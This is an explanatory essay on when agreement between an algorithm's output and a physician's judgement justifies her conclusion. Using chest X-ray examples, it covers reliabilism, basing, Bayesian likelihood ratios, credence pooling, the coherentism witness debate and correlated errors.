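# When agreement between an algorithm's output and human judgement justifies the human conclusion

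## What agreement is and what it would take for it to justify a belief

A person and an algorithm agree when both give the same answer to the same question. This has become common as software has taken on tasks that people also do, such as reading medical scans. For example, a physician may read a chest X-ray and conclude that the patient has pneumonia, an infection that fills part of the lung with fluid. An algorithm may then process the same X-ray and also output "pneumonia". Agreement like this raises a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and belief, about when it gives the person a good reason to believe the conclusion.

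The Nation's *Siriraj’s AI reads chest X-rays with 95% accuracy, used in 500,000 cases* (2026) describes an ordinary case, in which a Thai hospital developed a program to read chest X-rays and has since shared it with more than 145 other hospitals.

The physician already believed the patient had pneumonia before she saw the output. Much of the research on people who work with AI advice concerns what they should do when their answer and the system's differ. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe "appropriate reliance" as following the system when it is right and the person is wrong, and ignoring it when the person is right and the system is wrong. When the answers agree, the physician doesn't have to choose between them, but her confidence can change. A more confident physician starts antibiotics sooner and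 stops looking for a tumour that could explain the same shadow.

Let *y* be the true answer, *h* the physician's answer and *a* the algorithm's. Agreement means that *h* = *a*, whatever *y* is. Both answers may be right, or both may be wrong, which is false confirmation. The physician cannot check which is the case, because nobody knows *y* at the time of the decision. As Ferrario and colleagues remark, if she knew it, the algorithm's prediction would be redundant.

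The algorithm and the human must also be answering the same question, and agreement on one question is easily mistaken for agreement on another. Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports on a study in 41 Hungarian, Czech, Polish and Romanian hospitals, where an AI system analysed 494,688 chest X-rays for signs of cancer and radiologists checked the films it had flagged. The radiologists thought further tests were warranted in 4,288 cases. When the researchers counted the results, those tests had confirmed 209 previously undiagnosed malignant tumours, roughly one for every twenty cases, and 245 suspicious lesions were still under investigation. The AI and the radiologists agreed in those 4,288 cases that further tests were warranted, and it would have been wrong in most of them to treat this as agreement that the patient had cancer.

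### Truth, grounds and basing

The word "confirmed" doesn't distinguish between the physician's conclusion being true, her having good grounds for it, and her believing it because of those grounds.

A belief is justified if it is held on grounds good enough to make it reasonable, whether or not it is true. If a patient's chest X-ray shows a dense white patch and the patient has a fever and a cough, the physician's belief in pneumonia is justified even if the patch later turns out to be a tumour. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, explicitly allows for false justified beliefs, because a way of forming beliefs can justify them even if it sometimes produces errors.

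A belief can also be true without being justified. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) retells a case in which a novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice was guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified. Suppose the novice then learns that the expert agrees. This gives the novice a good new reason for the belief, but it doesn't make the original guess any better. Agreement with an algorithm can likewise give a person a new reason for a belief without improving their original one.

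Basing is the relation between a belief and the grounds on which the person actually holds it. Our physician may have noticed the white patch and yet believe the patient has pneumonia only because her last four patients had it. Her belief is then based on those four patients and not on the patch, even though the patch is good evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the example of the football coach Mike Ditka, who has excellent reasons to expect the Bears to win the Super Bowl but expects it out of wishful thinking. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that a bad basis does not make such a belief false. But the belief is unjustified, even though the person has grounds that could have justified it.

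Philosophers usually analyse basing as a kind of causation, though some disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer who works out a sound argument for a client's innocence. The argument alone cannot overcome the lawyer's wish to see the case closed. The lawyer comes to believe the client is innocent only through faith in fortune-telling cards, which give the same answer. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman was unconvinced, because the cards alone produce the belief. The story resembles a case of agreement, since two sources give the same answer, but the lawyer's belief depends on only one of them. A physician who reads the film competently but believes in pneumonia only because of the algorithm's output is in much the same position.

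Reliability is how often a source gives true answers on a stated kind of case. An algorithm may be right on 95 of every 100 films of standing adults and far less often on films of infants, so a physician who knows the figure but not the kind of case it covers knows little about how reliable the algorithm is on a given film. Smart and colleagues cite image classifiers that are accurate on pictures like those they were trained on but brittle on real-world scenes. The kind of case can also be too narrow to be useful. Goldman observed that if it contains only one instance, every source is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

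A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief had. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes that a widget is blue and then learns that a blue light is shining on it. If the physician learns that a technician gave the algorithm another patient's film, the match no longer supports her conclusion, although her own reading of her patient's film still does. A CT scan showing clear lungs would weaken her justification more, because it is evidence against pneumonia itself.

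A defeater can be false. Goldman imagines a man named Jones whose trustworthy parents wrongly tell him that his memories of being seven are fabrications. The memories are accurate, but if Jones keeps trusting them despite what his parents said, his beliefs about that year are not justified. By the same reasoning, if a trusted colleague mistakenly reports that the algorithm is malfunctioning, the match may no longer justify the physician's conclusion, even though it was sound.

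### Four ways a match can arise

How much agreement supports the human conclusion depends on how the agreement came about. In the cleanest arrangement, the physician records her reading of the film before seeing the algorithm's output, and the algorithm processes the film without her reading as an input. Someone compares the two results only after both are final.

More often, the person who makes the judgement also compares it with the algorithm's output. She may make her judgement before she sees the output. Radiologists call this second-reader use, and *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, defines it as switching the system on after the radiologist has read the scan. The output can't influence her first reading, but it may strongly influence her final opinion, because she can re-examine the scan after seeing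 the output. Unless she wrote down her first reading, she may later be unsure what it was.

Or she may see the output first. In concurrent use, the algorithm's results are on the screen while she reads. In first-reader use, as *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* explains, the algorithm analyses the images before the radiologist does, and she then examines the candidates it has marked. The study that Origo describes worked this way, and so does the drafting of reports by AI. According to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Samir Abboud, the chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, could finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds by dictation and now checks an AI draft in about 45. When a radiologist signs such a draft unchanged, the file records an agreement, but nobody can tell from it what she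 would have concluded from the image alone. Origo notes a similar gap in the cancer study, which had no control group, so nobody can yet say how many of the 209 tumours the doctors would have found unaided.

Finally, the algorithm may have been trained on judgements like the person's. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, describes a model trained on more than 5 million pairs of chest X-rays and reports. Where radiologists wrote the reports, the model's outputs derive from radiologists' opinions, including the mistaken ones. Training happens beforehand, while the other three arrangements concern the order of events on the day, so this one can be combined with any of them. A physician who records her reading before she sees the algorithm's output may still be comparing it with an output that reflects the habits of her own profession.

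### How a classifier can be right for a bad reason

The algorithm in the X-ray case is a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories by a rule learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. To build one, engineers collect many films, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The computer represents each film as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The program uses a large set of adjustable weights to combine those numbers into a single score, and it outputs "pneumonia" if the score is above some threshold.

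At the start the weights are arbitrary and the outputs are useless. The training procedure compares the outputs with the attached answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until most outputs match the answers. The engineers then test the classifier on films they had left out of the training.

Nothing in this procedure refers to lungs. Any pattern in the numbers that reduces the error can gain weight, and people generally cannot tell from the finished weights which patterns those were. Smart and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier. We may know that it identifies the flycatcher correctly a very high percentage of the time without being able to see which features of the picture produced the answer.

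A hypothetical hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the film. Engineers train a classifier on 1,000 of the hospital's films, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The mark appears on 450 of the pneumonia films and 50 of the others, so the classifier can get 900 films right by answering "pneumonia" exactly when the mark is present, ignoring the lungs. If it does this, it will score about 90 per cent again on further films from the same hospital, provided the mark is distributed in the same way. But at a second hospital, where every machine prints the mark, it will answer "pneumonia" for every patient. It will therefore agree with any physician there who concludes "pneumonia", whether she is right or wrong.

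The mark's link to the answer is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in the training data by accident of how the data arose. A white patch in the lung is a genuine indicator, a feature whose connection with the fact in question holds across the cases where the algorithm is used. The patch appears because infected lung tissue fills with fluid and blocks X-rays, which happens in both hospitals. It can still mislead, since fluid from a failing heart can also whiten a lung.

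Where the algorithm is used matters to the definition, because a connection that is real in one environment can fail in another. Dragonflies, for example, find water by the polarized light that comes off its surface. Oil polarizes light far more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck, as Smart and colleagues describe.

Bias is systematic error in one direction, often against one group of people. If a classifier misses pneumonia in women more often than in men, averaging over more films will not remove the difference. A good overall score can hide this. An algorithm that is right on 95 per cent of all films could be right on only 75 per cent of those from a group that supplies a tenth of them and about 97 per cent of the rest. Ferrario and colleagues warn that people and AI systems working together can likewise perform excellently on average while gaps in error rates between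 groups grow.

A physician who sees only a model's output cannot tell how the model reached it, and she is likely to assume that its reasons match her own. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses heat maps, coloured overlays that show which areas of a lung image counted most towards an output but not what about those areas was important. Critics of the technique expect clinicians to assume that the model used the features they would have used themselves. Clinicians who assume this would mistake agreement on the answer for agreement on the grounds for it.

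### Two views of what justifies a belief

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman reached it by comparing ways of forming beliefs. We regard beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which are mostly right, but not when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization, which are often wrong. He proposed that reliability explains the difference. How reliable a process must be is vague, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above one half. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable or be able to explain how it works. For this reason, Smart and colleagues think the theory suits opaque classifiers, and Ferrario and colleagues build on a descendant of it, computational reliabilism. Cases like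 that of Jones led Goldman to add a condition that the person must not have had another reliable process available, such as taking proper account of contrary evidence, that would have led them to drop the belief. A reliabilist would therefore need to find out how often beliefs formed the way our physician formed hers are true.

The opposing view is that the person needs reasons they can grasp. It belongs to internalism, the position that justification depends only on what is in the person's own mind or open to their reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, but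 BonJour denies that it is justified, because Norman has no reason for it from his own perspective. The demand for reasons is pressing with algorithms because many of them give an output without any, as Lange (2025) observes in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, hold that where a computed result is to guide action, a responsible assessment of its reliability must rest on justification internal to the person concerned. On this view, a physician who becomes more confident because an excellent classifier agrees with her, but who knows nothing of its record, is in Norman's position. If she has read sound test results for films like this one, she has a reason she can grasp, even if nobody can tell her how the classifier arrived at "pneumonia". Internalists can still disagree about whether that reason is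 enough.

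## How agreement between independent judges raises the probability of being right

A reliabilist cares how often matched conclusions are true. Three numbers determine this: *p*, the probability before anyone looks at the output that the physician is right; *s*, the probability that the algorithm agrees with her when she is right; and *f*, the probability that it agrees with her when she is wrong.

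She is right and has a match with probability *p* × *s*. She is wrong and has a match with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. Among all her matched conclusions, the share that are right is therefore

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. In this form the rule becomes

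odds after agreement = odds before agreement × *s* / *f*

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) starts from the same odds form in its account of how a person should respond to other people's opinions. The factor *s*/*f* is the likelihood ratio of agreement.

Suppose that the physician is right about 80 per cent of films and the algorithm about 90 per cent, whether or not the patient has pneumonia, and that "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are the only possible answers. Suppose also that their answers are conditionally independent: given the true answer, one party's answer tells us nothing further about the other's. When she is right, the algorithm agrees if it is right too, so *s* = 0.9. When she is wrong, it agrees only if it is also wrong, so *f* = 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9. Her odds go from 4 to 36, and the probability that she is right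 goes from 0.80 to about 0.973. Out of 1,000 films, the expected counts are:

| | Algorithm agrees | Algorithm disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right (800 films) | 720 | 80 |
| Physician wrong (200 films) | 20 | 180 |

The algorithm agrees with her on 740 films, and on 20 of those they are both wrong. She is right on only 80 of the other 260, so a disagreement lowers the probability that she is right to about 0.31. The algorithm has sorted her original conclusions into a large group that deserves more confidence and a smaller group that deserves much less, but the number that are true is still 800. A physician who becomes more confident after every match and ignores every mismatch is misusing the algorithm.

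Two good readers whose answers are conditionally independent will still often agree, because the state of the patient's lungs affects both answers. As Easwaran and colleagues point out, one person's high confidence in a claim is evidence that the claim is true, which makes it more likely that the next person will be confident too. Conditional independence excludes any further connection, such as a tendency to go wrong on the same films. If the films that mislead the physician also tend to mislead the algorithm, *f* is above 0.1 and the figure of 0.973 is too high.

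The algorithm's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much its agreement raises the probability that the physician is right. A program that outputs "no pneumonia" for every film is right 95 per cent of the time in a clinic where 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia. But when the physician concludes "no pneumonia", the program agrees with her whether she is right or wrong, so *s* and *f* are both 1 and her odds don't change. Agreement from a coin toss, with *s* and *f* both at 0.5, also leaves her odds unchanged. The same is true of the classifier that had learned to detect the portable machine's mark, once it is used in a hospital where every film carries the mark.

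Frequent agreement does not make a match more valuable. Suppose an algorithm agrees with the physician 99 per cent of the time when she is right and 33 per cent of the time when she is wrong. A match triples the odds that she is right, raising the probability from 0.80 to about 0.92. Another algorithm agrees with her 30 per cent of the time when she is right and 3 per cent of the time when she is wrong. Its matches are much rarer, but a match raises the probability from 0.80 to about 0.98. If an algorithm agrees with her less often when she is right (*s*) than when she is wrong (*f*), a match lowers the probability that she is right. Easwaran and colleagues call such a source an "anti-expert" and suggest that most of us know of political pundits and film critics who fit the description.

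### Agreement on one answer out of many

Now suppose that the physician must choose between five explanations for a white patch on the film: pneumonia, a tumour, fluid from a failing heart, a collapsed part of the lung, and bleeding. She is still right 80 per cent of the time and the algorithm 90 per cent. When the algorithm errs, it is equally likely to output any of the four wrong answers, so each comes up 2.5 per cent of the time.

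If she is right, the algorithm agrees with probability 0.9, as before. If she is wrong, it agrees only when it gives the same wrong answer, which has probability *f* = 0.025. The likelihood ratio rises from 9 to 36, her odds rise from 4 to 144, and the probability that she is right becomes about 0.993. False confirmations fall from 20 to 5 in 1,000 films. With *k* possible answers and an algorithm of reliability *r* whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, *f* is (1 − *r*)/(*k* − 1), so it shrinks as *k* grows.

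Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, makes the same point with a robbery example. Two witnesses report that Steve did it, and another two report that Steve, Martin or David did it. Both pairs agree fully, but the first pair's agreement is much more striking because the claim is so specific. One measure of coherence, which Olsson takes from Tomoji Shogenji, reflects this. It divides the probability that two statements are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. With ten equally likely suspects, the measure is 10 for the pair who name Steve and about 3.3 for the pair who name three men. Olsson doubts that our intuitions are clear enough to make this the only plausible measure. He also notes that more specific claims are less probable to begin with. Agreement on a specific answer therefore gives a bigger boost to a claim that may have been unlikely.

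The gain also depends on errors being spread across the possible wrong answers. If the algorithm and the physician nearly always answer "pneumonia" when they are wrong, *f* rises back towards 0.1, because the other three wrong answers are hardly ever given. Easwaran and colleagues make a similar reservation about people working out their shares of a restaurant bill. Someone whose true share is $44 could easily arrive at $43 or $45, but hardly at $385. Two people are therefore more likely to agree on a wrong figure than the number of possible figures would suggest.

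### Agreement on something rare

The physician's 80 per cent was an average over all her conclusions. When a disease is rare, her "ill" and "healthy" conclusions can differ widely in how often they are true, which the average doesn't show.

Doctors describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly identifies. Suppose the physician and the algorithm each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, they err independently, and 1 per cent of patients have the disease. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill. The physician correctly calls 90 of these ill, but also calls 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients ill. Only 90 of her 1,080 "ill" diagnoses, or about 8 per cent, are right.

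The algorithm agrees with her about 81 of the 90 patients who are ill and about 99 of the 990 who are not. Both therefore call about 180 patients ill, and 81 of them are, so a patient they both call ill has about a 45 per cent chance of being ill. The likelihood ratio is 9, as in the pneumonia example, but the odds that she is right start at 1 to 11 instead of 4 to 1. A third independent judge of the same quality who also said "ill" would raise the probability to about 88 per cent.

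Matches on "healthy" are much more reliable, with only one wrong out of 8,020. If a hospital counted all the matches together, it would find that the physician and the algorithm were right in almost 99 per cent of the cases in which they agreed. But a patient whom both had called ill would still be more likely to be well than ill.

### Upco, a rule for combining degrees of belief

So far the physician has given a plain answer, but often she will instead have a degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence and express as a number from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule covers this case in principle, but to apply it she would need to know how likely her colleague, or the algorithm, was to report each possible credence if the patient had pneumonia and if the patient did not. Easwaran and colleagues think that people seldom have such expectations. For example, someone who has just met a professor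 from Helsinki has never considered how confident that professor would be about anything.

They propose a shortcut that they call "upco", for "updating on the credences of others". If one person has credence *p* in a claim and the other has credence *q*, both should move to

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Each person multiplies their own odds by the other's. The formula goes back at least to George Boole's 1857 article on testimony. It gives the same result as Bayes' rule if the chance that the other person reports credence *q* is proportional to *q* when the claim is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false. Suppose a colleague's reports meet this condition and she rounds her credence to the nearest tenth. She reports 0.9 with probability 9/55 if the claim is true and 1/55 if it is false, so that report multiplies the odds by 9. A report of 0.5 is equally likely either way, so it leaves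 the odds unchanged.

In the pneumonia example, credences of 0.8 and 0.9 again combine to give 0.72/0.74, or about 0.973. For questions with several possible answers, one multiplies the two credences in each answer, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. If the physician gives 0.8 to one of the five explanations, the algorithm gives it 0.9, and each divides the remainder evenly among the other four, their combined credence in it is about 0.993.

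Upco has a property that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy: the combined credence can be higher than either person's original credence. They illustrate it with a case from David Christensen. A doctor is 0.97 confident about a drug dosage, having allowed for her own fallibility, and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 0.96. Averaging would lower her confidence slightly, to 0.965, which seems wrong because her colleague has just supported her. Upco raises it to more than 0.998, because it is very unlikely that both doctors have misjudged the dosage so badly. Similarly, two friends who are each 60 per cent sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should both move to about 69 per cent, whereas averaging would leave them at 60.

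*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) lists several conditions that a rule for combining credences might satisfy. One is that the result should stay within the range of the individual credences. Another is that if everybody has the same credence in a claim, the group should have it too. Multiplicative rules such as upco, which allow synergy, break both. The conditions are reasonable for a statement of what a committee thinks, but less reasonable for a physician who wants to learn from a second opinion, because they would prevent agreement from ever counting as evidence.

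Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, build on work by Franz Dietrich to offer an explanation of why multiplying is the right operation. For opinions about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Suppose two people start with no view about the bias and each toss the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. If they combine their resulting opinions by upco, they reach the same opinion as a single person who had seen 20 heads in 40 tosses, without either telling the other what they saw. On this reading, the physician gains confidence from a match because the other party's opinion reflects evidence that she did not have.

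The explanation also shows where upco can go wrong. If someone is 70 per cent sure of an election result from one poll, and a friend is 80 per cent sure from a separate poll, they should end up more than 80 per cent sure. If the friend's 80 per cent already takes account of the first poll, they should stop at 80. The two credences are the same in both cases, so upco alone gives the same answer.

Easwaran and colleagues accept that dependence is a problem. In one of their examples, two people with credences of 0.6 confer and both move to 0.69. A third person, who starts at 0.8, then hears from each of them. If she applies upco to both reports, she reaches 0.95, although the three original opinions justify only 0.9, because she has counted the other two people's opinions twice. In this simple case she can correct the mistake by giving each report half its usual weight. They leave open whether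 a simple formula exists for correlated opinions in general. This gap is serious for the physician, because she and the algorithm may share evidence or errors, and she doesn't know how much.

Information that both parties had from the start should also be counted only once. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California, where 80 per cent of days are sunny, planning a day at the beach. If one of them is 80 per cent confident of sunshine on Saturday, the others learn nothing, because they all assumed that already. The correction is to divide the combined odds by the odds that everybody started with. In the rare disease example, the physician should have odds of 1 to 11 that the patient is ill after reading the film, and the algorithm's output on its own would justify the same odds. Multiplying these gives 1 to 121, a probability below the 1 per cent base rate, even though both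 results were positive. This happens because both figures already include the base rate, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing by the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives 9 to 11, which is the 45 per cent that we found by counting patients.

Agreement also cannot justify more confidence in a chancy event than the highest chance the event might have. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three, and two people are each 60 per cent confident that it will land heads. Applying upco directly to those credences gives 69 per cent, which is higher than the chance of heads for either kind of coin. Easwaran and colleagues recommend applying the rule to the question of which coin it is, which raises the credence in heads only a little above 60 per cent. Similarly, if a drug works for at most two thirds of patients like this one, no amount of agreement should make a physician 90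 per cent sure that it will work.

Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* gives a further argument for upco, based on the order in which a person hears opinions. If an opinion changes her mind about one claim, she should adjust her related beliefs too. If she then hears an opinion about one of those, the order in which she heard the two opinions shouldn't normally affect her final beliefs. They prove that, among rules meeting four fairly mild conditions, only upco guarantees this. One condition is that it makes no difference which party holds which opinion. They defend this condition for people who are equally competent and well informed, and say that upco may be unsuitable when one party has more information. A physician who has examined the patient and an algorithm that has processed only the film are not obviously equals in this sense.

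### Can agreement create justification from nothing?

In all these examples, each party was somewhat reliable on its own. Philosophers have long argued about whether agreement could justify a belief even if neither source deserved any trust by itself. This question is part of the debate about coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together and not by resting on a foundation. Philosophers usually discuss the question using examples of witnesses.

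In 1946, C. I. Lewis imagined relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same circumstantial story. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, quotes his conclusion that any one report may confirm the story only slightly, while their agreement makes it highly probable. The odds formula supports this conclusion. Suppose the story starts with a probability of 1 per cent, and each witness is one and a half times as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. One witness raises the probability to about 1.5 per cent, ten raise it to about 37 per cent, and twenty raise it to about 97 per cent.

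But Lewis insisted that each report must have some credibility of its own. He argued that if seeming to remember something gave no presumption in its favour, no amount of agreement between memories would make any of them credible (quoted in Roche, *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*).

Laurence BonJour, whose clairvoyant Norman appeared earlier, thought Lewis had misunderstood his own example. He argued in 1985 that the witnesses need no initial credibility because, as long as their reports are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. The argument is attractive because if twenty people who have never met all pick out the same man, it seems that something must explain their agreement.

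In 1997 Michael Huemer proved that, on a natural reading, BonJour's claim conflicts with the probability calculus. A witness has no credibility if hearing their report leaves the probability of the story unchanged. Such a witness is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, so *s* = *f* and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the witnesses are also conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is still 1 however many witnesses agree. Poston reports that Erik Olsson later extended the result to models with several hypotheses about how reliable the witnesses are.

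Roche describes a crime with ten suspects, each with a probability of 0.1 of being guilty. Twenty witnesses with no credibility independently accuse one of them, Smith. By the theorem, the probability that Smith is guilty is still 0.1. This is hard to accept at first, because it seems unlikely that twenty liars would all happen to choose the same innocent man.

Olsson and Shogenji found the mistake in this reaction. With ten suspects, a liar has nine false names to choose from, so an accusation has no effect on the probability only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Twenty liars all naming Smith would be an extraordinary coincidence, but finding twenty truth-tellers among such witnesses would be equally improbable, so their agreement leaves the probability of Smith's guilt unchanged.

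People probably find BonJour's claim convincing because they picture a different kind of witness, who is as likely to be honest as not. Such a witness accuses Smith with probability 1/2 if Smith is guilty and 1/18 if he is innocent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. One accusation raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. These witnesses have considerable credibility even though they are right only half the time, because there are many more wrong answers than right ones. If "no credibility" meant only that a single report is too weak to make belief reasonable, BonJour would be correct, and he and Lewis would hardly disagree.

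### Replies that change the assumptions

The theorem is valid, so anyone who wants to resist its conclusion has to reject one of its premises or question its relevance. Huemer himself came to think that a coherentist could reject a premise. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* summarises his 2011 paper of the same title, in which he gave up conditional independence. That condition was meant to exclude cases where one witness copies another, but a weaker condition also excludes them. The coherentist needs only that, once one witness has told the story, the other is more likely to tell it if it is true than if it is false.

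Suppose that if the story is true, both witnesses tell it 40 per cent of the time, neither does 40 per cent of the time, and each tells it alone 10 per cent of the time. If it is false, both tell it 10 per cent of the time, neither does 10 per cent of the time, and each tells it alone 40 per cent of the time. Each witness then tells the story half the time whether or not it is true, so one witness's report, considered without the other's, is no evidence. But the two are four times as likely to both tell it if it is true than if it is false, so BonJour's claim seems to hold after all.

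Huemer noticed that the witnesses' joint silence is then evidence for the story as well. In the example, both stay silent four times as often when the story is true as when it is false. No coherentist wants that result. To avoid it, Huemer suggested a different reading of "no credibility", on which a report adds nothing if the other witness fails to back it up. We can change the numbers to fit this reading. If the story is true, both tell it 40 per cent of the time and neither does 20 per cent of the time. If it is false, the figures are 10 and 50 per cent. Exactly one tells it 40 per cent of the time in either case, so an unsupported report is now neutral. A joint report is strong evidence for the story, and joint silence is evidence against it.

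The repair, however, brings back credibility in Lewis's sense. Each witness now tells the story 60 per cent of the time when it is true and 30 per cent when it is false, so the first report doubles the odds before anyone has asked the second witness. The same happens with any numbers that satisfy the revised conditions. Huemer concluded that probability theory doesn't refute coherentism, though he still finds coherentism implausible.

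Poston questions whether probability is the right tool. He uses Paul Thagard's model ECHO, which scores statements by how well they explain one another. Given one report from a witness about whom nothing is known, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain it equally well and receive the same score. When several witnesses with no observed contact give the same report, the truthful explanation scores higher, as BonJour expected. This may be a good account of how people reason about witnesses, but a score for explanatory fit doesn't measure how often a conclusion is right. A physician who learned that the truthful explanation scored higher would still not know how many of her matches were false confirmations.

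Roche accepts the theorem but denies that it threatens coherentism. Coherentists hold that no belief is justified independently of other beliefs. They can still accept that a person's beliefs, taken singly, are some guide to the truth. This is a plausible defence of coherentism, but it does not affect Lewis's point about witnesses.

### A hunch and an untested algorithm

Suppose the physician has only a hunch that the patient has pneumonia, and her hunches on yes-or-no questions are right half the time. If an algorithm with a tested reliability of 90 per cent independently agrees, the probability that she is right is 0.9. This is a good reason to believe the conclusion, but it comes entirely from the algorithm, since she would have had the same reason if she had read the output without having a hunch.

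If nobody has tested the algorithm, she doesn't know *s* or *f*, but a match can still raise her probability of being right, depending on what else she knows about the algorithm. Suppose she has reason to think it is equally likely to be 90 per cent reliable or no better than a coin toss. Averaging over the two gives *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, and a match raises her probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If, for all she knows, the algorithm is as likely to be wrong nine times in ten as right nine times in ten, both averages are 0.5 and a match doesn't change her probability.

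Her justification for the higher figure can be no stronger than her reason for expecting the algorithm to be reliable. The developer's success with similar programs might be such a reason. If her hunch is no more accurate than a coin toss, the match is not evidence that the algorithm is reliable, because a good algorithm and a useless one would each agree with her half the time.

A match with an untested program can be weak evidence even when a question has many possible answers, although chance then seems a less likely explanation. Suppose she guesses pneumonia out of five possible diagnoses because it is common, and the program outputs "pneumonia" for most films because it was common in the training data. The program would have matched her guess almost as often if the patient had had a tumour. She cannot estimate *s* and *f* from the match, but she could by running the program on a few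 hundred films with known diagnoses.

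## When the person and the algorithm share evidence or errors

The physician who is right about 80 per cent of films reached 0.973 after a match only because her errors and the algorithm's were conditionally independent. Now keep both reliabilities and change only which films the algorithm gets wrong. In 1,000 films she makes 200 errors and the algorithm makes 100. Suppose that all 100 of its errors fall on films that she also gets wrong, so that it repeats half of her errors and makes none of its own. With two possible answers, the counts are:

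| | Algorithm agrees | Algorithm disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right (800 films) | 800 | 0 |
| Physician wrong (200 films) | 100 | 100 |

Now *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.5. A match only doubles her odds, from 4 to 8, and the probability that she is right rises from 0.80 to about 0.889. If she assumes independence, she will expect one match in 37 to be a false confirmation, but one in nine is. Mismatches are now more informative, because she is wrong in all 100 of them, whereas under independence she was right in 80 of the 260.

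The algorithm's errors could also all fall on films that she reads correctly. It would then agree with her on 700 films, and she would be right about every one. In general, if both are wrong on a share *d* of the films, the probability that she is right after a match is

(0.7 + *d*) / (0.7 + 2*d*)

With these reliabilities, *d* can be anything from 0 to 0.1, and independence corresponds to *d* = 0.02. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hospital choosing between two models that are both 90 per cent accurate. One might fail on exactly the cases where the hospital's clinicians fail, while the other catches what they miss, and the hospital could not see this difference in the accuracy figures.

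### Where shared errors come from

The physician and the algorithm usually start from the same image. If the patient moved during the exposure, or a technician filed it under the wrong name, both answers are based on the same defective evidence. The overlap can be harder to notice when a program processes the whole patient file, because it may already take account of the blood test that the physician is about to add as a separate reason. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, warn that physicians who overlook this overlap will make systematic errors.

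Difficult cases can lead the physician and the algorithm to make errors together even when nothing else connects them. Suppose half the films are easy and half are hard, and the physician is right about 95 per cent of the easy ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones, while the algorithm is right about 99 and 81 per cent. Their overall reliabilities are still 80 and 90 per cent, and within each group their answers are independent. Yet they are both wrong on about 34 films in 1,000 instead of 20, and a match raises the probability that she is right to 0.956 instead of 0.973. If she can tell that a film is hard, she should use the figures for hard films, where a match raises that probability from 0.65 to about 0.89.

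Amoei and colleagues recount that in 1986 Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had shown a year earlier that this should happen whenever some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

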